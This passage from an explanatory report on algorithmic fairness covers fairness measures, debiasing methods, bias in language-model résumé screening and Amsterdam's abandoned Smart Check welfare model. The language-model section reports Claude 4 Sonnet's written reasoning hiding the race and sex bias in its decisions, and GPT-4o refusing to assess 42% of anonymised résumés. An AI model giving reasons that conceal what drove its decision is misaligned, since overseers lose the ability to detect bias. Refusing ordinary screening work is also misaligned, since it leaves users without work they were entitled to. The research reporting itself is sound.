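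Hellman therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. In the example with equal precision, group A's error rates are both 30%, but group B's false positive rate is 7.5%, a quarter of its 30% false negative rate. The program seems to give members of group B the benefit of the doubt more often. Hellman treats such a gap as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the system is adding to an earlier injustice, but doesn't claim that the gap is itself unfair.

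Hedden's coins also produce a gap of this kind, since the ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate is about 3 in room A and 1 in room B. This doesn't refute Hellman, because a sign of unfairness can appear where nothing is unfair. But an auditor who finds such a gap still has to look for other evidence of bias, because by Chouldechova's equation, unequal base rates are enough to produce one when precision and false negative rates are equal.

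The division between belief and action is also less sharp than Hellman suggests. If a score of 7 meant a 40% risk in one group and a 60% risk in another, a judge who knew this would have reason to treat people with the same score differently. Kleinberg and colleagues give this as a reason to want calibration.

Other people who judge fairness by a model's errors don't require equal error rates across groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, who consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve that accuracy without unreasonably worsening predictions for advantaged people. The impossibility theorems don't rule out this standard, because it doesn't require any two rates to match. But someone has to judge how much worse predictions for advantaged people may get.

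In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) try to connect the measures to people's welfare. They give conditions under which equal error rates are equivalent to "envy freeness" and equal precision is equivalent to "prejudice freeness". When those conditions hold, each side of the COMPAS dispute was defending something a defendant might reasonably want.

### One threshold and unequal error rates

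Corbett-Davies and Goel make a statistical argument against comparing error rates. Suppose a court knows every defendant's true risk of violent reoffending, given the available features, and detains everyone with a risk of at least 25%. Of 200 younger defendants, 100 have a 10% risk and 100 have a 40% risk. Of 200 older defendants, 160 have a 10% risk and 40 have a 40% risk.

Of the younger defendants, 150 wouldn't reoffend (90 + 60), and the court detains 60 of them, a false positive rate of 40%. Of the older defendants, 168 wouldn't reoffend (144 + 24), and the court detains 24 of them, a rate of 14%. The court treats defendants with the same risk alike, but the error rates differ because more of the younger defendants are high-risk. To equalize the rates, the court would have to either also detain 48 older defendants who have only a 10% risk or release some younger defendants who have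 a 40% risk.

For Corbett-Davies and Goel, discrimination depends on whether people near the threshold face the same standard. An error rate averages over everyone, including people far from the threshold, so it reflects how risk is distributed in a group more than how the court makes decisions.

The paper illustrates this with the Broward County data, in which police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Suppose society would accept detaining four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies detaining defendants whose risk is at least 25%. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would be to raise this threshold to 31% for Black defendants and lower it to 17% for white defendants. (The paper attaches these two figures to the wrong groups, but its subsequent argument makes the direction clear.) The court would then detain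 some white defendants whose risk is below 25% and release some Black defendants whose risk is above it. If most victims of those released were also Black, both groups would be worse off.

A lower false positive rate can even be a bad sign. Suppose police start arresting young people for minor drug offences, which brings to court another 100 younger defendants who pose almost no risk of violence. The court releases them all. The younger group's false positive rate falls from 40% to 24% (60 out of 250), although the only change is that more young people have been arrested.

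A program can have a higher false positive rate for one group without being worse at judging that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel measured how often a model gave a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender of the same race. The model did this 76% of the time for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants, even though its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. When they deliberately made Black defendants' scores less informative, the false positive rates became equal only after the 76% had fallen to 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

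Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument assumes that the risk estimates are right. If police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, a court that applies one threshold to predicted arrests is holding Black defendants to a stricter standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this, and suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers think are less distorted. The estimates also depend on the features used to make them. The younger defendants with a 40% risk might be a mixture of people with risks of 10% and 70% whom the court can't tell apart. A low-risk person in that mixture is treated like others with the same score rather than like others who are equally safe.

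Using a single threshold also means assuming that each kind of mistake is equally harmful to everyone who suffers it. Detention may do more harm in a community that has already lost many people to prison, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that this could justify different thresholds. Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and that researchers should study how automated decisions affect people's welfare. This objection is stronger against lenders than against courts, because a lender can apply the most profitable threshold to everyone and still leave a poor neighbourhood without credit.

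Some people also doubt that fairness means treating people according to their risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airports, where everyone has their bags scanned even though some passengers are more likely than others to be carrying something forbidden. Many people would think it less fair to search only the passengers with high risk scores. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) rejects the search for the right measure, arguing that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people.

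### What fairness costs in accuracy

The conflict between fairness measures is different from the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The trade-off is the accuracy an organisation loses by meeting one chosen measure, which can be a lot, a little or nothing. The conflict remains even if a program becomes less accurate. If a program tossed a coin for every defendant, groups A and B would have equal error rates, but its precision would be 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

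In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) rated every possible rule for a yes-or-no decision on how well it serves the decision-maker and how fair it is by a chosen measure. A rule is on what economists call the Pareto frontier if no other rule does better on one count without doing worse on the other. Wilms and Heitz proved that, for a wide range of fairness measures, every rule on the frontier applies a threshold to people's probability of success, and that the threshold may differ between groups. No technical method can do better than the rules on the frontier with the same features. The No-Free-Fairness theorems also take the features as fixed.

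People would not necessarily accept a rule on the frontier. Under some fairness measures, the mathematically optimal rule selects the people in one group who are least likely to succeed, which is unfair to the stronger candidates in that group.

The first steps towards equality often require only a small sacrifice. In an illustration by Wilms and Heitz, a good decision gains 1 and a bad one loses 0.5. If these were a lender's profits and losses on each loan, the lender would do best to lend to anyone with at least a one-third chance of repaying. Lending to someone with a 30% chance would lose only 0.05 on average (0.30 − 0.35), while lending to someone with a 10% chance would lose 0.35. A lender therefore loses little if it can narrow a gap by approving people just below its threshold, but much more per loan if it has to approve people far below it.

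This may help explain why some researchers have found hardly any trade-off between fairness and accuracy. One example is a paper by Rayid Ghani and colleagues, *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, which *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) cites.

Both goals can also improve together when a system is far from the frontier, as with property tax in the United States. Counties tax each home in proportion to its estimated value, but they tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too high a rate. The cause is often the same as in Kenya's means test. When a county has too little information about a home, the safest estimate is close to the average.

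In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), Smith, Harvey and colleagues studied 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023. They built two simple models for each of 2,059 counties, one using three facts about each property and the other using every fact available. Using every fact significantly changed both accuracy and fairness in 908 counties, and improved both in 907 of those. Adding census information about neighbourhoods to counties' existing valuations significantly changed both measures in 238 of 1,619 counties, and improved both in 229 of those. Although the census information didn't include race, on average it lowered valuations in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black.

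More information reduces the pull towards the average, so owners' tax bills become both more accurate and fairer. But appeals can make valuations more accurate while making the tax less fair. Successful appeals correct real mistakes, but mainly for richer people, because owners of expensive homes appeal more often. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth.

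The result also depends on how Smith and colleagues define fairness. They wanted each home's valuation to be proportional to its sale price, so perfectly accurate valuations would be perfectly fair, but perfect predictions can fail demographic parity. Smith and colleagues note that other researchers have found trade-offs in criminal justice, child welfare, hiring and advertising, often when they required demographic parity or equalised odds. In most of the 1,619 counties, the census information didn't significantly change both measures, and counties that already have good models may have less room to improve both.

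An organisation that reaches the frontier has to choose between the two goals, and people don't agree on one answer for every case. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues asked 777 people in the United States about automated decisions on medical insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. Participants' preferences among fairness, accuracy, privacy and protection from tampering depended heavily on the setting. They also tended to see unfair decisions as inaccurate.

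## Methods for removing bias and what they achieve

An organisation that has chosen a measure of fairness can correct a system by changing the training data, the training procedure, or the finished model's decisions. All of these corrections are programming. If one of them always worked, someone could defend the claim that good data and good programming guarantee accuracy and fairness by counting that correction as part of good programming.

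### Reweighting the training data

In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) proposed giving each past case a weight before training. For a case with a particular group and label, the weight is

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label).

The numerator is how common that combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it is in the records. Suppose 50 men and 50 women applied to an employer, which hired 30 of the men and 10 of the women. Half the applicants were men and the employer hired 40% of all applicants, so hired men would make up 20% of the records if hiring were unrelated to sex. They make up 30%, so each hired man gets a weight of 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67.

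| | Number of people | Weight | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men, hired | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Men, rejected | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Women, hired | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Women, rejected | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |

Both groups now have a weighted hiring rate of 40%. During training, a mistake about a hired woman counts three times as much as a mistake about a hired man.

Reweighting the training data, which Amsterdam did for its welfare-fraud model, can remove prejudice that reaches a model through a proxy, such as an applicant's district. In one example, a lender's officers approved 90% of group B and 50% of group A regardless of their finances. A model that used only applicants' districts gave the two groups average scores 14.4 points apart. Reweighting makes the approval rate in the training data 70% in both districts, which removes the gap.

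But balanced training data don't guarantee balanced decisions. Suppose the employer hired everyone with a degree and nobody else, and 30 of the men and 10 of the women had degrees. The rule "select people with degrees" fits every record, whatever the weights, so the model can learn it and keep selecting 60% of men and 20% of women.

Kamiran and Calders also tried changing the labels. In the example, the employer would relabel ten rejected women as hired and ten hired men as rejected, choosing the people whom a preliminary model ranked closest to the borderline. In their experiments, this method and a form of resampling that duplicates or removes borderline cases were especially good at reducing the gap with little loss of accuracy. Relabelling makes sense if prejudice caused the gap, but if the original labels were right, for instance because they recorded who repaid a loan, it makes some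 of them false.

### Constraints during training

Nieto, Larrazabal and colleagues (2021), in *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning*, argue that developers often can't fix unfairness by resampling or reweighting, and suggest adding a fairness measure to the loss function. Training then balances the model's errors against the gap between groups.

Suppose one rule makes 100 mistakes and selects two groups at rates 20 percentage points apart, while another makes 120 mistakes with a gap of 5 points. If each point of the gap counts as one mistake, the totals are 120 and 125, so training picks the first rule. If each point counts as two mistakes, the totals are 140 and 130, and training picks the second.

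Developers seldom know in advance what price to put on the gap. They can instead set a limit ε and ask for the most accurate rule h that satisfies

|P(h selects | group A) − P(h selects | group B)| ≤ ε.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turns this problem into a series of ordinary classification problems. The procedure trains a model, measures the gap between groups, adjusts the penalty for that gap, and retrains the model with new weights on the cases. It works with any type of classifier and with many definitions of fairness, including equalised odds. Training requires data on people's groups, but the finished model doesn't have to use it. The procedure handles one definition at a time, and Agarwal and colleagues left the trade-offs between several definitions to later research.

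### A separate threshold for each group

An organisation can also keep the model unchanged and adjust the score each group needs to qualify. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* applies this method to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. It assumes that a lender profits from applicants with at least an 82% chance of keeping up with all their debts. If the lender applies one threshold to everyone, Black people who would repay are much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would.

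The lender can fix this by lowering the threshold for some groups until the same share of reliable borrowers qualifies in each, a standard the paper calls equal opportunity. A stricter standard, equalised odds, also requires the same share of defaulters to qualify, and one threshold per group usually can't achieve both. The lender then needs two thresholds for a group. It accepts everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and decides at random for those in between.

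The table compares the lender's profit under each rule with the most it could make by setting each group's threshold purely for profit.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
| --- | --- |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

These thresholds are legally problematic because two applicants with the same score can get different answers because of their race. Courts can object to such treatment even when the statistics support it. Kamiran and Calders cite a 2011 ruling by the European Court of Justice that stopped insurers from charging women less than men, although men had more accidents. They designed their own methods to use group membership only in training, and accepted that the system would have less information when making decisions.

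American investigators have avoided group thresholds for similar reasons. *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle*, by Black and Stoyanovich, reprints a 2023 article by Black, Naidu and colleagues about Upstart, which sells lending software. In 2020 Upstart agreed with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, that a law firm would examine its model for racial discrimination. The firm found a legally relevant gap between Black and white applicants' approval rates. When it looked for a better model, it ruled out using different models for different groups because that could have created a new legal risk.

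### Which method works best

Researchers long assumed that adjusting thresholds was too crude to be the best method, and hundreds of papers claimed to improve on it. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that many of the comparisons were unfair. Researchers usually set thresholds to make error rates exactly equal across groups but allowed a small gap when they tested other methods, which reduces accuracy less. The other methods also often started from a better underlying model.

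Cruz and Hardt therefore allowed every method the same gap between groups. They also undid each model's fairness correction, by choosing the thresholds that made it most accurate, to see how good its scores were. They trained about 11,000 models on 11 tasks from six datasets, covering topics such as income, employment and health insurance. For each task, they took the model with the most accurate scores and adjusted only its thresholds. At every level of equality, the adjusted model matched or beat all the other methods they tested.

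The result fits a theorem from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, which says that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, adjusting their thresholds gives close to the best possible decisions under equalised odds. Other fairness methods can still help to produce good scores. In three of the five main census tasks, a model trained with one of them produced the most accurate scores. Cruz and Hardt studied only tables of data, not images or text, and they measured fairness only by equalised odds. An organisation that can't lawfully use group membership in its decisions also can't use the winning method.

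More recent tests generally support threshold adjustment but show that it can go wrong. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested corrections on synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones. The data were made with differential privacy to protect the people in the original records. Corrections made after training remained reliable, while those made before or during training were more fragile.

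In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied a widely used threshold tool to 21 combinations of model and task, aiming for equal selection rates across groups (demographic parity). The tool narrowed the gap in nine of the 14 combinations where the rates had differed by more than 20 percentage points. It widened the gap in three of the four where they had differed by less than five points. In farm lending, for example, it raised one model's gap between types of business from 0.9 to 3.1 points.

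Most of the failures with large gaps came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test data included only one Native American defendant, so that group's selection rate could only be 0% or 100%. When Narla ignored groups of fewer than 30 people, the tool succeeded in 13 of the 14 cases. (Five of the 14 used the same law-school records, so they are less independent than the count suggests.)

The remaining failure involved a model of pupils' results that had almost memorised its training data. The tool chose thresholds using those same records, and on new records the gap between boys and girls grew from 23.5 points to 36.3. When Narla chose the thresholds using records the model hadn't seen, the gap shrank to 0.7 points. The data and code were otherwise the same, so a developer could run a respected correction without a bug and still widen the gap.

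### Levelling down

A correction can achieve parity by treating the better-served group worse without helping anyone else, which critics call levelling down.

Suppose a lender approves 90% of the people in group B who would repay and 10% of those who would default. In group A, where its records are less informative, the rates are 70% and 30%. The lender can meet equalised odds by ignoring its model for a random half of group B and tossing a coin for each of them. This changes group B's rates to 70% and 30% too. Out of every 100 people in group B who would repay, 20 fewer get loans, and nobody in group A gets a better decision.

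Something similar happened in one of Narla's tests, on American consumer loans. The original model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes as for those in the highest. After the correction, the two rates were almost the same, but the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, although only 20% of all borrowers actually defaulted. The original model had predicted default for less than 4% overall. An auditor who looked only at the ratio would have judged the correction a success. The fairness constraint may not be the only cause of the increase, because the tool also began to give defaulters as a group the same weight as the much larger group who repaid. Narla didn't test the two changes separately.

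Defenders of equalised odds reply that it gives companies a reason to improve their predictions. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* states that under equalised odds a lender must "classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group". In the credit-score example, this makes loans slightly harder to get for reliable borrowers of every race. But it also costs the lender a fifth of its profit, which the lender can win back by predicting better for the group it serves worst. Without the rule, improving predictions for a small group may never be worth the effort to the lender.

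This argument is strongest when the lender could buy better information but has chosen not to, and weaker when nobody knows which features would help, as with the children's school grades. In the meantime, part of the harm falls on reliable borrowers who lose their loans. The paper also recommends adjusting thresholds only when better features and more data are no longer an option, and by then an incentive to find them can't achieve much.

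Another reply is that parity doesn't have to be so strict. Under equal opportunity, the lender in the example could keep approving 90% of group B's reliable borrowers and lower the threshold for group A until 90% of its reliable borrowers also qualified. The lender would make more bad loans, which would hurt it and some of the borrowers who defaulted, but it wouldn't refuse any good applicant just to equalize the rates. Allowing a small gap also helps. In one case Cruz and Hardt illustrate, letting error rates differ by up to five percentage points removed the need for random decisions.

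The objection is also weaker when the number of places is fixed. If a college with 100 places admits fewer people from one group, it admits more from another, so somebody gains. A fraud detector doesn't have a fixed number of people to flag, so making it wrongly accuse more people in one group doesn't spare anyone in the other.

### Correcting the cause

Addressing the cause of a disparity can often avoid levelling down. The retrained face-recognition programs made fewer errors on darker-skinned women without making more on lighter-skinned men, and adding records narrowed the gap between men and women in Chen and colleagues' census data. Both changes improved the predictions, whereas adjusting a threshold only changes how an organisation uses its existing predictions.

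A better label can also change which members of a group a system selects. Suppose the hospital that chose patients for extra care by their predicted costs had kept that label and lowered the threshold for Black patients. More Black patients would have got help, but the system would still have picked those with the highest predicted costs, and could have missed a very ill person who rarely saw a doctor. Adding health to the label also helps to find the sickest people within each group.

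Sometimes the best change is to simplify the rule. A model that predicts arrests may predict crime better without the neighbourhood feature, because arrests depend partly on where police patrol. The investigators at Upstart tried a version of this by building models with different combinations of features and comparing their effects on Black and white applicants. They found a less discriminatory model with an acceptable drop in performance, in their view, but the search took so long that Upstart had already updated its own model. Black, Naidu and colleagues think the investigators might have done better by looking across the whole system for the source of the gap between the two groups, instead of trying one set of features after another.

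Finding the source of bias is difficult, partly because fairness measures can't identify it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* describes two hypothetical lenders. The first adjusts people's scores using a feature that reveals their group, such as the language they speak at home. The second scores people by wealth, which alone determines whether they repay. The paper constructs the two cases so that scores, groups and outcomes have exactly the same statistical pattern. Any test that uses only those three facts must give the same result for both lenders, though most people would call only the first lender's method profiling. To tell them apart, an auditor has to know what the features mean and how they affect repayment.

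Training in machine learning doesn't automatically provide that knowledge. In a study by Black, Naidu and colleagues, 37 students who had already taken a machine learning course heard a lecture on how design choices cause harm. They then chose a real use of machine learning and tried to explain where a harm might come from and how to prevent it. Many struggled even to say what the system should predict. The researchers also surveyed research on fairness and found much more work on adjusting models than on choosing the problem or on what happens after launch.

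### Telling a language model not to discriminate

An employer that screens résumés with a large language model usually can't retrain it or choose its training data. The easiest correction is to instruct the model to ignore race and sex. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested this in Japanese with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o. They put male and female names on 60 otherwise identical résumés and asked the models to score them out of 10. On average, the female versions scored 0.16 points higher without the instruction and 0.14 points higher with it, a reduction too small to distinguish from chance.

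Other researchers have had mixed results. Keita and colleagues cite one study in which fairness instructions reduced bias against disabled people and another in which they only hid bias. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Neither a statement about fairness nor a request for reasons consistently reduced the differences in how the models treated men and women. Asking for reasons made the models less willing to hire anyone, by as much as 40% in one comparison.

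Instructions can also work in a simple test but fail in more realistic conditions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried four instructions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of principles. When the models saw little more than a résumé, the gaps in interview rates were below two percentage points. For a more realistic test, the researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

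When given details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates over white ones by 6 to 9 points. For Mistral Small, a smaller model, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points. Across all tests, gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions and 15 points for particular combinations, always in favour of Black or female candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

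The three commercial models no longer showed the gap in the Meta test when asked to reason in writing before answering. The gap returned when Karvonen and Marks told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so a manager who read the explanations wouldn't have noticed the bias.

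### Removing names and editing the model

Hiding the name on a résumé works better than asking a model to ignore it. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced names with a placeholder, the advantage for women fell from 0.139 points to 0.004 in the models they could test. This was almost certain to happen, because the male and female versions differed only in the name. As a side effect, GPT-4o refused to assess 42% of the résumés with placeholders.

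Real résumés contain clues to race other than names. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a majority-white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models they tested favoured candidates from the Black colleges. An employer could delete the colleges too, but would then lose information about candidates' education.

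Correcting the scores afterwards is risky because the bias doesn't always run in the same direction. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports that job advertisements asking for cultural fit lowered some models' scores for non-white candidates, while inclusive wording led some models to favour them. Adding a fixed number of points to one group's scores could therefore correct the bias for one advertisement and increase it for another.

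Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information about race and sex inside the model. As a language model reads, it represents the text at each stage as a long list of numbers, v. The researchers gave a model matched texts about, for example, Black and white people, and averaged the numbers for each group. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u that tracks race. They then replaced v with

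v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u measures how far the list points in that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the average is 3 for white candidates and 1 for Black candidates, b is 2, and the formula sets everyone to 2. Nobody has to know in advance which group the model would favour.

They made this edit at every stage of four models that anyone can download. In the realistic tests, the gaps fell to under one percentage point in most cases and below 2.5 in all. The researchers had found the directions using short invented scenarios that stated or implied people's race and sex, yet the edit also worked on real résumés and on the clues from colleges. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points for three of the models and by 3.7 for the fourth.

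This is the most successful of these corrections for language models, but the evidence for it is narrow. Karvonen and Marks only compared Black candidates with white candidates and men with women, and most of their tests had no detailed job description. They also measured whether a model treats matched candidates alike, which doesn't establish that it picks the best ones. An employer that rents a commercial model over the internet can't make the edit, because only the developer has access to the model's internal numbers.

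## Corrected systems in use, compared with human decision-makers

Researchers have tested most fairness corrections on stored records, where mistakes harm no one. In 2023 Amsterdam tried one on actual welfare applicants, using a program called Smart Check that it had spent about four years developing. The city had consulted academics, paid Deloitte for advice, assessed the effects on human rights and tested for bias. It also gave journalists the code and ran their tests on its own records, so outsiders know far more about Smart Check's failure than about most others.

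### The plan for Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find mistakes in a larger share of their applications, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Projected savings were €2.4 million a year, according to one internal document.

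Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The features didn't include sex, age or nationality, and the developers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that makes it easier for staff to see how it reached a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

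The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

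The city also consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates. After hearing their objections, the city dropped age and several other variables. The council still wanted the project stopped. It wrote in March 2022 that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate.

### What the city chose to equalise

The city tested fairness using the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. The false positive rate divides the same number by only those in the group who did nothing wrong. Officials thought needless investigations were the main harm and wanted to spread them evenly across groups. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because the city needs true outcomes only for the people it flagged, while the false positive rate also depends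 on how many unflagged applications were in order.

The first model had these results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

By the city's measure, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants because it was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag them than Dutch applicants. Among flagged applicants, however, the flag was more often wrong for those who were Dutch, as the last row shows.

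The table also reveals the base rates. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group whose applications were in order, so

base rate = 1 − (false positive share)/(false positive rate).

This gives 1 − 13.70/25.86, or 47%, for Dutch applicants and 1 − 17.68/43.88, or 60%, for non-Dutch applicants. These percentages aren't rates of fraud, since an application could deserve investigation because of a paperwork error. They also depend partly on what caseworkers thought of the applications that the model didn't flag. If caseworkers were quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants, some of the 13-point difference would be due to prejudice.

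With these base rates, the city could have met its own standard and still flagged innocent non-Dutch applicants more often than innocent Dutch ones. Suppose it had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group. That would be 26% of the innocent Dutch applicants and 35% of the innocent non-Dutch ones.

### The correction and the pilot

The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city tried to correct only the nationality bias. Among the applications in the training data that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from non-Western applicants and more to those from Western applicants.

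In tests, this nearly closed the gap in false positive shares. The model also appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that needed a closer look. But it was still more likely to wrongly flag men, and reweighting had widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people. The city hadn't included parenthood in its own bias analysis.

The city then ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men, so both original biases had reversed. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The city estimated it had spent about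 €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The sources disagree about some dates. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms (Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*) gives April to July. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the project in the autumn of 2024, almost a year after Groot Wassink's announcement.

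More importantly, Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, but Pulitzer Center writes that a person reviewed the same applications. If nobody reviewed them, any comparison between the model and the caseworkers has to rely on the caseworkers' earlier results.

The city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the pilot more favorably, stating that it "yielded positive results" on the chosen metrics and ended because of the council's concerns. That description is hard to reconcile with the pilot's figures, or with Groot Wassink's explanation that he would have struggled to defend an algorithm with "enormous bias".

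### Why the bias might have reversed

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain why the model flagged so many people. The same score can represent a different probability when the mix of cases changes. If half the training cases deserve investigation, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of new applications deserve it and nothing else has changed, the odds fall to 1.27 × 0.07/0.93, which is a probability of about 9%. A threshold of 0.56 would then flag many people who had very likely done nothing wrong.

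The city could easily have raised the threshold, but the reversal needs another explanation. Distribution shift is plausible, because a correction that fits one set of applicants can overshoot with another. Suppose that in testing, the uncorrected model wrongly flagged 18% of non-Dutch applicants and 14% of Dutch ones, and reweighting lowered the non-Dutch figure by four percentage points. If the uncorrected model would have wrongly flagged 14% of both groups in the pilot, the same correction would leave non-Dutch applicants at 10% and Dutch applicants at 14%. Such a difference between testing and the pilot could easily have arisen, because the model had learned from people whom caseworkers had picked out and then had to score everyone who applied.

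City staff decided which flags were mistaken, and their standards could also have changed. If they judged some groups' applications more leniently during the pilot than before, the measured bias would have changed even if the model's behaviour had not.

Chance may also have played a part. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, for example, the model might have wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, or 22% more women. A difference at least this large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. With twice as many wrongful flags for each sex, it would occur only about 3% of the time. The strength of the evidence for a new bias against women therefore depends on the number of wrongful flags as well as the ratio.

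These explanations are compatible, and group totals alone can't distinguish between them. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records. When it reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it couldn't exactly reproduce its earlier results. The city would have learned more if several officials had judged each application without seeing the score, and if it had investigated a random sample of the applications that the model passed.

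### Does narrowing one gap always widen another?

Reweighting reduced the difference in false positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, but it substantially increased the difference in the share of flags that were wrong. Lighthouse Reports says this kind of result is mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ, and claims that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition".

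The impossibility theorems don't go that far. They prove that the measures can't all be equal at once, which leaves room for several gaps to narrow together. The first model's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had withdrawn a quarter of the flags on non-Dutch applicants, chosen at random. The gaps between the two groups, in percentage points, would have changed like this:

| Measure | Gap before | Gap after |
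| --- | --- | --- |
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 5.2 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| False negative rate | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Four of the five gaps shrink and the fifth stays the same. This method would be a bad way to run a welfare office, because it ignores suspicious applications at random and treats people differently because of their nationality. A more accurate model would be a better way to narrow the gaps, and a perfect one would narrow all five. Amsterdam's correction widened one gap, but this wasn't mathematically unavoidable.

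### Back to the caseworkers

While developing Smart Check, the city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which organisations seldom do before they introduce a program. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that the corrected model disadvantaged in the pilot. When the city dropped Smart Check, it returned to relying on the caseworkers' decisions.

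Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, found this hard to accept. He pointed out that ending the pilot was also a decision to use a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, and noted that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. The city has promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

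The officials who ran the project were disappointed but drew different lessons. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and refine the model. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser, thought the city might have been wrong to start with such a complicated system, and said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

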